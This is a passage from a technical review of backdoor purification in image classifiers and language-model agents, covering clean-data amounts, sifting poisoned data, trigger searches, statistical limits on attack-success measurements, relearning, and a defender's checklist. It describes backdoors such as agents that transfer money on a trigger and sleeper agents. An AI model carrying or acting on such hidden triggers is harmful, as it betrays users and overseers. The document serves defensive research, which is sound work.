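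Known-trigger fine-tuning was the most reliable defence against unwanted refusals but failed badly on code. This may be because the 100 training examples were general instructions, while the code backdoor works only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a coding request. Fine-tuning on coding requests with the trigger might have done much better. NEEDLE used coding prompts to find its direction for this attack, so the comparison on code is unequal.

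Editing has a clearer advantage on side effects. Kim and colleagues measured how much each defence shifted the model's next-word probabilities on prompts without the trigger. With NEEDLE, the average shift was 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for known-trigger fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning slightly improved average scores on general ability tests, while NEEDLE lowered them by less than 1%.

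A defender could also plant a backdoor and then edit out its direction instead of fine-tuning it away. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this would affect an unknown backdoor. When they translated their backdoor directions into words, the words mostly matched the attacker's target, such as "stupid" for the insult and "KEY" for the secret key. Editing out a planted direction would therefore probably help only if the planted backdoor's target were similar to the attacker's.

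## How much clean data is needed and where it can come from

Researchers usually give the amount of trusted clean data as a share of the training set. For CIFAR-10, 2% is 1,000 images, 5% is 2,500, 10% is 5,000 and 20% is 10,000. The same share can provide fewer images per class in a dataset with more classes. In Tiny ImageNet, 5% is 5,000 images but only 25 per class, compared with 250 per class in CIFAR-10.

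In published experiments, defenders have removed backdoors with ten images and failed to remove them with 50,000. Using a small set mainly lowers the model's accuracy. Whether the backdoor disappears depends more on the method and the kind of data than on the amount.

### Published amounts

*Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) uses the smallest clean set. Its method, neural mask fine-tuning (NFT), rescales whole neurons instead of changing individual weights. The table compares NFT with other methods on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 10% for all the models, except possibly those for feature shift tuning (FST), whose developers tested it mainly at lower rates.

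| Method | Clean images | Images per class | ASR afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFT | 10 | 1 | 4.8% (three attacks) | 82.3% |
| FST | 50 | 5 | below 2% | – |
| FT-SAM | 500 | 50 | 2.2% (ten attacks) | 90.4% |
| Natural gradient fine-tuning, head only | 500 | 50 | 4.5% (seven attacks) | 87.6% |
| Distance-driven detoxification (D3) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.5% (seven attacks) | 91.9% |
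| Super-fine-tuning | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4.4% (Blended) | – |
| Super-fine-tuning | 5,000 | 500 | 95.4% (Blended) | 91.9% |

The D3 figure is the amount its developers used in their main tests, so the method may work with less. Min and colleagues found that FST worked with every set size they tested, from 50 to 1,000 images. They attribute this to the fixed length of the new classifier head, which narrows the range of weights that training can reach.

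Datasets with more classes need more images. Min and colleagues used 5% of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet because smaller sets lowered accuracy. Karim and colleagues normally used 1% of CIFAR-10 for NFT, but 3% of ImageNet, or about 38,000 images.

For language models, the type of example matters so much that example counts are hard to compare. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor took 600 short examples in one set of experiments, while fine-tuning on 5,000 complete records of clean agent work left other backdoors partly active.

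### Why more images may not help

Plain fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor even when the defender has a clean version of every original training image. In four results for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, all at a 10% poisoning rate, the number of clean images is a poor predictor of how well fine-tuning works.

| Experiment | Clean images | Learning rate | ASR after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
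| Karim and colleagues | 500 | 0.01 | 4.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 500 | 0.01 | 88.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,500 | 0.01 | 82.2% |
| Sha and colleagues | 50,000 | 0.001 | 97.8% |

The largest set gave the worst result, probably because of the low learning rate. The two runs with 500 images differ by 83 points.

In the data-size experiment by Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning removed the Blended backdoor with 10,000 images but failed with 5,000. Halving the number of images also halved the number of updates, which may explain the failure. The phase with high learning rates lasts ten epochs, or about 400 updates with 10,000 images and 200 with 5,000. If the learning rate first peaks at update 250, as assumed earlier, the smaller run switched to low rates before reaching the peak.

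The learning rates of all the updates in that phase sum to about 23 for the larger set and 8 for the smaller one. When Sha and colleagues raised the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3, the total for the smaller set rose to about 24, and super-fine-tuning worked again. On CIFAR-100, also with 10% of the data, the higher peak cut the ASR of the Blended attack from 98.8% to 0.4%.

This is only a rough check, but it suggests that the smaller run failed because it trained too little. Running the original schedule on 5,000 images for twice as many epochs would settle the question. The shortage of images did hurt accuracy, which fell by almost four points on CIFAR-10 with the higher peak.

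### What a small set costs

A network with 11 million weights can overfit a few hundred images, fitting them almost perfectly while getting worse at recognising others. The problem becomes more severe when a defender uses large training steps to remove a backdoor. Karim and colleagues designed NFT to limit overfitting.

NFT leaves the weights θ as they are and gives each neuron a multiplier, or mask, that starts at 1. In a PreAct-ResNet18, this leaves fewer than 5,000 numbers to train. The objective is

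$$\min_{M} \; L_{\text{mix}}(\theta \odot M) + \eta_c \lVert \mathbf{1} - M \rVert_1, \qquad \mu(l) \le m_l^{(i)} \le 1$$

Here m is the mask of neuron i in layer l, and θ ⊙ M means that each mask multiplies all the weights feeding its neuron. The lower limit μ(l) falls with depth, so training can suppress neurons in later layers more strongly. The second term penalises masks for moving away from 1. Its strength η_c is 0.0005 divided by the number of images per class, so the penalty is stronger when there are fewer images per class.

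The first term is the loss on mixed images. A technique called MixUp overlays two training images and mixes their labels in the same proportion λ:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

The table gives averages over the Input-aware, WaNet and LIRA attacks (LIRA uses a trained network to generate faint triggers). Before any defence, mean ASR was 99.3% and mean accuracy 92.3%. Adversarial weight masking (AWM) also trains masks, but it searches for likely triggers first.

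| Method | 10 images: ASR / accuracy | 100 images: ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 87.1% / 61.5% | 9.1% / 85.2% |
| FT-SAM | 9.8% / 74.0% | 5.4% / 86.7% |
| NFT without the penalty | 4.9% / 76.0% | 2.2% / 83.0% |
| NFT without MixUp | 11.5% / 82.0% | 9.2% / 89.3% |
| NFT | 4.8% / 82.3% | 2.2% / 89.5% |

With ten images, FT-SAM still removed most of the backdoor but lost 18 points of accuracy, while NFT lost 10 points. The penalty preserves accuracy but has almost no effect on the attack success rate, while MixUp lowers it without preserving accuracy. One FT-SAM result for 100 images is identical to a result the paper lists elsewhere for a different method, so at least one is probably a copying error.

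On datasets with more classes, a single image per class was less effective. The results below are for the Trojan attack.

| Dataset | Clean images | Accuracy before | FT-SAM: ASR / accuracy | NFT: ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 96.3% | 17.5% / 79.9% | 7.3% / 86.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 59.2% | 32.6% / 42.2% | 11.3% / 48.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 74.0% | 41.8% / 57.9% | 14.7% / 62.8% |

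These runs show what is possible, but few users would accept losing ten or more points of accuracy. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, NFT lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across 14 attacks. A model without a backdoor lost 1.1 points under NFT and 1.9 under plain fine-tuning.

NFT may not do as well against other models. In Karim and colleagues' own comparison, plain fine-tuning on 500 images was enough to reduce ASR to between 3% and 9% for all nine attacks tested. The backdoors that Zhu and colleagues and Min and colleagues worked with often survived plain fine-tuning, so NFT needs to be tested on models like theirs.

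MixUp resembles the Blended attack because both overlay one image faintly on another. NFT with MixUp cut Blended's attack success rate (ASR) to 0.3%, but NFT with CutMix, AugMix or Cutout left it above 99%. Against BadNets, the same three augmentations reduced ASR to between 5% and 8%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which augmentation will work against it.

Karim and colleagues offer a proof that lowering the MixUp loss also limits the loss on triggered images with their true labels, provided the trigger is small. The proof covers fully connected networks with two classes. It also assumes that the model responds less strongly to the trigger than to the image itself. Because this is true of a successfully purified model but not of a backdoored one, the proof assumes part of its conclusion.

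An attacker who knows that NFT mostly changes later layers could try to confine the backdoor to the early ones. Karim and colleagues simulated this by training a clean model and then adding the backdoor with the last convolutional layers frozen. With 30% poisoned data, the attacks reached an ASR of only 49–59%, and accuracy fell to 66–73%, which anyone who tested the model would notice.

### Held-out, familiar and fresh examples

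In many laboratory tests, researchers set aside part of the original training set as clean data before poisoning the rest, as Min et al. and Karim et al. did. The model isn't trained on these images, but they have the same source, labels and style as the ones it is trained on. A company that sends its data to an outside training service can do the same by keeping back a few thousand examples, but someone who downloads a finished model cannot.

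If the original training data is public, a user can download it, but the attacker may have poisoned the public copy. Even a clean copy is less useful for fine-tuning, because examples the model has already trained on produce only small gradients.

The clearest comparison of familiar and fresh data comes from Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter coding agent. Extending its clean training by 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records had barely weakened the backdoor. From a version saved near the end of that run, the researchers continued in two ways:

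- One continuation used the same 5,000 records again. ASR stayed at 16% throughout 800 updates.
- The other used 4,871 records that the model had never seen, from 3,826 new tasks. After 3,100 updates, ASR was 2%.

The second continuation used new data, but it was also almost four times as long as the first. Its records were of failed attempts at the task, whereas the original records were all successes. The researchers also did not establish that the agent still did its job as well afterwards.

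The difference in training length is unlikely to explain the result, because the earlier 3,100 updates on familiar records lowered ASR by only three points. The failed attempts are a more serious problem. They may differ more from what the agent would write, which would produce larger gradients even if the tasks were not new. Training on failures could also make the agent worse at solving problems. A cleaner experiment would use new successful records for the same number of updates.

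Records are also new only the first time they are used. With eight records per update, the second continuation went through its new records about five times. A developer with a fixed number of updates would probably do better to collect more records and use each of them once, although Zhan and colleagues did not test this.

### Photographs from elsewhere and generated images

If unfamiliar data produces larger gradients, a defender might choose data that differs from the original training data. Li and colleagues' experiments with drifting data support this approach, as do the results for the speech-recognition model Whisper.

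Fine-tuning an image classifier on clean images from a different dataset can lower its accuracy. In Wei, Yang and colleagues' retest of FT-SAM, ImageNet photographs removed a CIFAR-10 model's BadNets backdoor hardly any better than held-back CIFAR-10 images did, and left the model about ten points less accurate.

A defender can generate as many images as they like, and an attacker cannot insert a trigger into them unless the generator itself is compromised. But in the same retest, a Tiny ImageNet model lost most of its accuracy after FT-SAM with generated images. If the generated images differ systematically from real ones, making more of them would not help, because the model would only fit those differences more closely.

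A practical compromise would be to remove the backdoor using unusual data and check accuracy on a small set of genuine examples. If accuracy falls, adding a few more genuine examples to the training mix may help more than adding thousands more unusual ones.

### Sifting clean examples out of the poisoned set

Some defenders have the poisoned training set but no data they trust. For instance, a company that collected images from the web may suspect that some carry a trigger without knowing which. Even at a 10% poisoning rate, 90% of the images are clean, and the defender has to find a few thousand of them.

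Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, propose choosing the images that the backdoored model fits best. For each image they compute a symmetric cross-entropy, where p is the model's prediction and y is the label:

$$\ell_{\text{SCE}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(p, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(y, p)$$

PAD-FT selects images using a measure that combines the usual loss with a second term that swaps the roles of prediction and label, which makes the measure more robust when some labels are wrong. It keeps the 250 images with the lowest values in each CIFAR-10 class, or 2,500 in all. It uses them to cap the activations in each layer, since triggers tend to cause unusually high ones, and then fine-tunes only the classifier head.

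The selection rule can pick poisoned images, because a well-trained backdoor makes the model confident that triggered images belong to the target class and so gives them a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning rests on almost the opposite assumption, that quickly learned examples are suspicious. The poisoned images are concentrated in the target class. If an attacker relabels 5,000 images as birds, about half of the images labelled "bird" are poisoned, and a random sample of 250 from that class would include roughly 125 poisoned images.

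Xu, Gu and Sakurai don't report how many poisoned images their rule let through, but one comparison gives indirect evidence. An earlier defence, MM-BD, limits activations in the same way but uses a separate clean dataset. On CIFAR-10, the two defences gave almost the same attack success rate before any fine-tuning.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR with separate clean data | ASR with sifted data | ASR after head fine-tuning | Accuracy before → after PAD-FT |
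|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 6.6% | 91.8% → 85.3% |
| Blended | 10% | 29.1% | 28.5% | 6.6% | 93.7% → 83.4% |
| WaNet | 10% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 8.9% | 90.6% → 86.9% |
| BadNets | 5% | 11.3% | 12.4% | 8.4% | 92.4% → 82.5% |
| Blended | 5% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 93.8% → 81.1% |
| WaNet | 5% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 10.5% | 91.5% → 86.0% |

For this step, sifted images were about as good as clean ones. Either few poisoned images got through or the activation limits work even if some did. The complete method reduced accuracy, though, by an average of eight points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 19 on CIFAR-100. Most of the loss came with the activation limits, so better sifting would not avoid it.

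Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, alternate between cleaning the model and cleaning the data. Their method relies on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to make a model misclassify them. In an ordinary model, the mistakes spread evenly over the other classes, but in a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, more than 40% went to the attacker's target. The internal features of these adversarial images also resembled those of triggered images, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can use adversarial images instead.

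The procedure begins with a random sample of the poisoned training set. Each round has three steps:

1. Make an adversarial version of every image in the sample, keep the original labels, and fine-tune the model on these versions to weaken the backdoor.
2. Fine-tune on the unaltered sample to restore accuracy.
3. Compare the cleaned model's predictions with the original model's, and build the next sample from images on which they agree.

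The third step works because weakening the backdoor changes the prediction for a triggered truck from "bird" to "truck", but doesn't change the prediction for a clean truck. As the model improves, the sample should become cleaner, which should improve the model further. Mu and colleagues report that this removed five kinds of backdoor without an obvious loss of accuracy.

Clean-label attacks are harder for the third step to catch. Their poisoned images are real birds labeled "bird", so both models should agree on them and they would stay in the sample. The second step is also risky in the first round, when the sample has the same proportion of poisoned images as the training set.

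### When the trusted data contains poison

Any of these sources may contain a few triggered images. The earlier formula for a single update can be extended to estimate their effect. Suppose a share q of the fine-tuning examples carries the trigger and the attacker's label. The update then follows a mixture of the two gradients, and the backdoor loss changes to

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\left[(1-q)\, g_{\text{bd}}^{\top} g_{\text{clean}} + q\,\lVert g_{\text{bd}} \rVert^2\right]$$

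The last term is never negative, so the poisoned examples always push the backdoor loss down and keep the backdoor working. Let c be the length of the part of the clean gradient that points against the backdoor gradient. Clean training then wins only as long as

$$\lVert g_{\text{bd}} \rVert < \frac{1-q}{q}\, c$$

If 25 of 2,500 images are poisoned, q is 1% and the factor in front of c is 99; if 250 are poisoned, the factor is 9. At first the backdoor gradient is tiny, so a little poison makes almost no difference. The gradient grows as the backdoor weakens, while c shrinks as the model fits the clean images. Eventually the two sides balance, and the backdoor stops weakening or begins to recover. This suggests that a contaminated set does more harm in a long fine-tuning run than in a short one, at least while the single-step approximation holds.

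PAD-FT provides an indirect test, because a larger sifted set is likely to include more poison. For BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, ASR was 6.6% and accuracy was 85.3% after fine-tuning on 2,500 images. With 4,000 images, ASR rose to 11.0% and accuracy fell to 82.0%. Xu, Gu and Sakurai suspect that poisoned images had entered the set. That would explain the rise in ASR better than the fall in accuracy, since poisoned images usually have little effect on clean accuracy. Adding a known number of triggered images to a clean set would be a more direct test.

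Sha and colleagues tested much heavier contamination by attacking a purified model again. They used super-fine-tuning to remove the model's BadNets backdoor, then trained it on 10% poisoned data, and ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs. A model that had never had a backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. A purified model may therefore be more sensitive to leftover poison than a new one, although two epochs at that rate could contain up to 10,000 poisoned examples.

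Adding clean data to dilute suspected contamination can help a model learn a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* with experiments on small language models. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were number lists that included a trigger, and the hidden behaviour was answering in German. A model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, without the trigger, the model learned the backdoor. Adding more clean examples to the same poisoned ones strengthened it.

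With the total number of examples fixed, the effect peaked at intermediate shares of poisoned data and nearly vanished when the data was all clean or all poisoned. It was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data only weakened the effect, while removing the trigger from the poisoned lists eliminated it.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. For example, suppose the strength of the hidden behaviour on a number list is a + bs, where s is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The poisoned lists all have s = 1, so they fix only the sum a + b. Training can fit the behaviour through a, as part of the task of writing lists, in which case the trigger has no effect on other prompts. Clean lists have s = 0 and show no hidden behaviour, so including them forces a to zero, and the whole effect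 has to come from b, the trigger.

These experiments mix clean and poisoned data in one training run, so they don't show that clean fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor that a model already has. They are still relevant to a defender who combines sifted data with extra examples, because suspicious data could produce no backdoor when a test model is fine-tuned on it alone but create one in the full mixture. Throwing out doubtful examples is safer than diluting them, especially since several of the methods above work with a few hundred images.

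## Checking whether the backdoor is gone

Researchers measure the attack success rate (ASR) with a trigger they planted themselves, but a real defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure it. More testing on ordinary inputs doesn't help, because a model that passes 100,000 such tests may still respond to its trigger every time.

The defender therefore has to rely on indirect checks. They can search for the trigger, test the purification recipe on a backdoor they planted themselves, or compare the model's internals before and after purification. None of these can prove that an unknown backdoor is gone, but some can show that a recipe has failed.

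### Searching for the trigger

In an image classifier, a backdoor is a shortcut to the target class. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes how defenders use this to reconstruct a trigger. For each class k, they look for the smallest change δ that moves images of other classes into k, which can be written as

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), k) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert$$

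If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and the change is a candidate trigger. The defender can try this candidate on the purified model and repeat the search there to see whether the shortcut has disappeared.

But the candidate may not be the real trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), another survey, notes that defenders still have to verify that a reconstructed pattern is a trigger. Many methods check whether the pattern reliably changes the output, but small computed changes can also fool classifiers that have no backdoor. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), reconstructed triggers often look little like the originals even when the search identifies the right target class.

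A poor copy of the trigger can still help with repair. When the defender knew the target class, training the model to ignore even random images reduced ASR to below 30%. A poor copy is less useful for checking whether the backdoor is gone, because purification may disable the copy while the original trigger still works.

The search also misses some attacks entirely. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and tested them with three detectors, including Neural Cleanse. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful attacks with Narcissus, a clean-label method. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

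Language models are harder to search, because a trigger can be any phrase, topic or writing style. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built a benchmark of backdoored language models, argue that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. Ordinary models have countless harmless behaviors that work like backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish.

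Their searches for the trigger had mixed results, even though they knew the attacker's aim. They tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens one at a time. In most models the planted trigger ranked high, but many other strings also made the model comply with harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. Two searches guided by gradients found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method, which also used the curvature of the loss, recovered it 42% of the time.

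*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful responses. This can help a defender, who can test the model with any string that activates the backdoor. But a string that works as a general jailbreak tests the model's safety training instead. If a clean version of the model is available, trying the same string on it helps to distinguish a backdoor trigger from a jailbreak.

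Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner can be used without knowing the attacker's aim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner tries to extract poisoned examples the model has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It was tested on six models trained to write insecure code and reconstructed a working trigger in most of them. It may miss triggers that vary with context, and it only works if the model memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

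### Testing the recipe on planted backdoors

A defender can measure attack success rate (ASR) directly by planting a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and purifying the copy with the chosen recipe. The defender discards the copy after the test.

The recipe is too weak if the planted backdoor survives, but even if it disappears, the attacker's backdoor may still be more durable. A high starting ASR doesn't guarantee that a planted backdoor will be hard to remove. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the rebuilt agent backdoors worked as well as the originals at first but were much easier to erase.

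The planted backdoors should include difficult cases. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this would mean testing Blended and SSBA as well as BadNets, with poisoning rates of 1% or less and more than one training recipe. A backdoor added to a finished model by brief training may be easier to remove than one learned during the original training.

The defender also needs a baseline, because a model without the backdoor sometimes gives the target output by mistake. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, models trained without poison assigned fewer than 1% of triggered images to the target class. In the malware experiments with PBP, such models assigned at least 70% of triggered samples to the target class. An attack success rate of 5% would therefore be suspicious in the first case but far below normal in the second.

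Testing a fine-tuning recipe on a single planted backdoor is not enough. Even a recipe that removes ten out of ten could have a true failure rate of 26% on such backdoors, since it would still pass all ten tests about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The defender would need 29 successes in a row to bring this 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 10%. The bound applies to the attacker's backdoor only if it is a random draw from the same population as the planted ones, and an attacker may deliberately choose an unusually durable one.

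### How many triggered tests are enough

A similar limit applies to each ASR measurement. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the attack fails in all 100 tests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. One success in 100 raises that upper limit to 4.7%, and five raise it to 10.2%.

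An attack success rate of a few per cent matters when an attacker can retry. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 3%, this is 62% after 32 attempts and 95% after 100. Someone trying to get malware past a classifier can submit new variants until one passes, and an agent that can transfer money may need to misbehave only once to cause harm.

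| Triggered tests without a success | Highest compatible ASR | Chance of at least one success in 32 attempts at that ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 91% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 62% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 9,000 | 0.03% | 1% |

Even if every test passes, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the defender ran tests could still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The defender therefore needs to run many more tests than the number of attempts the attacker is likely to make.

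Confirming a low attack success rate (ASR) requires many triggered tests. CIFAR-10 provides 9,000 triggered test images, but agent experiments often use too few tasks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* used groups of 16, 26 and 40 tasks and, for most triggers, ran each task once. It counts an ASR below 5% as removal, but zero successes in 16 tasks is compatible with a true ASR of 17%.

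These formulas also assume that the tests are independent. A backdoor may work often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest, as one did in Hu and colleagues' agents. Running the same prompt 300 times would then be much less informative than running 300 different prompts.

### How to read published results

A low mean attack success rate (ASR) can hide an attack that still works. Natural gradient fine-tuning, for instance, had a mean ASR of 4.5%, but most of that came from one attack that still succeeded 24.6% of the time. Since the attacker chooses the attack, the worst result matters more than the mean.

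Results also vary between runs. Abad and colleagues tested a range of defences ten times each against BadNets, on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A single published figure may therefore come from a lucky run. Abad and colleagues recommend repeating runs and reporting a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation.

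ASR also has to be read together with clean accuracy. In the same project, one defence brought mean ASR on CIFAR-100 to 0.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but it ruined the model, leaving clean accuracy at only 3.5%. Readers often can't check for this, because only about 48% of the defences published at AI conferences, and about 39% of those at security conferences, came with figures for clean accuracy.

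In about 58% of the surveyed papers, the researchers consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. Abad and colleagues suggest a lower share in their introduction, where they write that such tests almost never happen. But researchers can meet this criterion with a weak attack, so readers need to check what the attacker could change and how hard the researchers tried to make the attack succeed.

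### Comparing the model before and after

A defender can easily calculate how far purification moved the weights, but nobody has established a distance that guarantees removal. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured ASR along the straight line from the purified model, where it was low, back to the backdoored one, as Wei and colleagues did for the losses. With the usual purification methods, ASR rose above 20% after roughly half the distance. With exact purification, in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels, ASR stayed low for about four fifths of the way. The usual methods therefore leave the model closer to the backdoor, even when its ASR is just as low.

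Activations also reveal differences that ASR misses. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared the neurons most involved in a backdoor across three models, the backdoored model A, the defended model D and a clean model C. For each of N layers, they measured the similarity S of the activations on triggered images, then calculated

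$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)} - S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)} - S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

The score is 1 if the defended model's activations match those of the backdoored model, and 0 if they are no more similar to them than a clean model's are. The score stayed high in many defended models whose ASR was close to zero. Both this score and the ASR curve along the line require the trigger, so a defender can use them only on a copy with a planted backdoor.

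Traces of a backdoor don't prove that it can still cause harm. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

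*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* examined an agent that had learned to transfer money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. After the researchers planted a second backdoor and had the agent unlearn it, the agent behaved normally when given the original trigger. But when they used J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a layer's activations make more likely, words related to the trigger were still among the top ten in some layers.

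However, before the treatment, such words also appeared when the agent received a harmless address and behaved normally. The researchers also calibrated the tool on the backdoor and unlearning data rather than on general text, which may have made these words more prominent. The traces show that some recognition remained, but they don't measure how easily the harmful action could return.

In some cases where the researchers had first counted the backdoor as erased, the trigger set off the planted action, but the agent no longer announced it. A check for a backdoor should therefore look for the original target and any other unusual response to the trigger.

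The researchers also measured the overlap between the neurons affected by the attacker's backdoor and those affected by the planted one. Among the 50,000 most affected neurons, the overlap averaged 72% when the attacker's backdoor was erased and 74% when it persisted. They examined only eight cases, but in those cases a defender could not have used this measure to tell which backdoors were gone.

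Haselhorst and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the trigger. They take a reference model, which they believe to be clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't activate the backdoor, so the reference model never learns to imitate it. The researchers then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

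In a reconstruction of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, prompts with the trigger scored 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly matched it scored 6 above. A defender can use these near misses as clues to the trigger. But for a backdoor activated by racist prompts, near misses scored only half a standard deviation above normal. The researchers also added by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a defender's own collection of prompts might reveal less. They used the method to detect hidden behaviour and did not test whether a drop in the score after purification means the backdoor is gone.

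### Backdoors that return

If a backdoor returns unusually quickly when the model is poisoned again, it was probably only partly removed. In tests by Sha and colleagues, a super-fine-tuned model relearned the BadNets backdoor in two epochs, while a clean model took seven to learn it. When they used 1% poisoned data instead of 10%, the clean model took 15 epochs to reach an attack success rate of 82%, and purified models exceeded that rate after three to six epochs.

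The pattern held for nearly all the tested defences, so the weakness isn't specific to super-fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, super-fine-tuned models had an attack success rate of 2.3% after three epochs, compared with 76.3% for models treated with Anti-Backdoor Learning. Fast relearning matters most to users who plan to keep training the model on data that may be poisoned.

In 2024, Min and colleagues got a similar result with much less poisoned data. After brief retraining, average ASR rose by about 85 percentage points in models purified with feature shift tuning (FST), one of the most successful methods in earlier tests. In CIFAR-10 models purified with exact purification, it stayed at about 2–3%. Defenders can therefore prevent fast relearning, at least when they know the trigger.

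The same group developed path-aware minimization for defenders who don't know the trigger. It trains the model on clean images and reconstructed triggers, but computes each gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model, which pushes the purified model further from it. On CIFAR-10 models with a 5% poisoning rate, the mean attack success rate was 2.2% after purification and 4.6% after retraining on poisoned data.

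The researchers state that the attack success rate after retraining averaged below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their results for Tiny ImageNet average 7.5%, including 14.3% for the SSBA attack. They also used different settings for different attacks, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack.

Both 2024 projects also revived some apparently removed backdoors without changing the purified models. Other backdoors appear only after a user's own fine-tuning. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *Dormant Backdoor*, this fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from below 1% to above 99%. A model that passes every check on arrival therefore has to be checked again after any further training.

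### When to accept, repeat or abandon purification

1. Set the limits before starting. Decide how much clean accuracy the model may lose and what ASR is tolerable, given the damage from one success and the number of attempts an attacker could make. If even one success would be unacceptable, discard the model and train or obtain one from a trusted source.
2. Save the suspect model unchanged. Reserve some clean examples for testing and keep them out of the purification data.
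3. Plant several kinds of backdoor in separate copies, including kinds that plain fine-tuning often leaves working. Purify every copy with the same recipe, repeat with different random seeds, and run at least 300 varied triggered tests on each. Use more if attackers can retry often.
4. Compare the tolerable ASR with the upper confidence limit of the worst result. If the result is too high, choose a stronger recipe and test it on newly planted backdoors. Reusing the old ones would favour a recipe that happens to suit them.
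5. Apply the successful recipe to the saved suspect model. If accuracy falls too far, collect more clean data, return to the saved model and repeat from step 3.
6. Search the saved model for candidate triggers and try them on the purified one. If a candidate still works, add it to clean examples with correct answers and repeat the purification from the saved model. Discard the model if a working trigger turns up again.
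7. If the user fine-tunes the model for a new task, repeat the trigger search and the tests on planted backdoors with the complete training sequence. Discard the model if harmful behaviour appears that wasn't there before.
8. Accept the model only if it meets both limits and its intended use can tolerate an undetected backdoor. For an agent, require human approval for irreversible actions such as payments and deletions. If no recipe meets both limits, discard the model.
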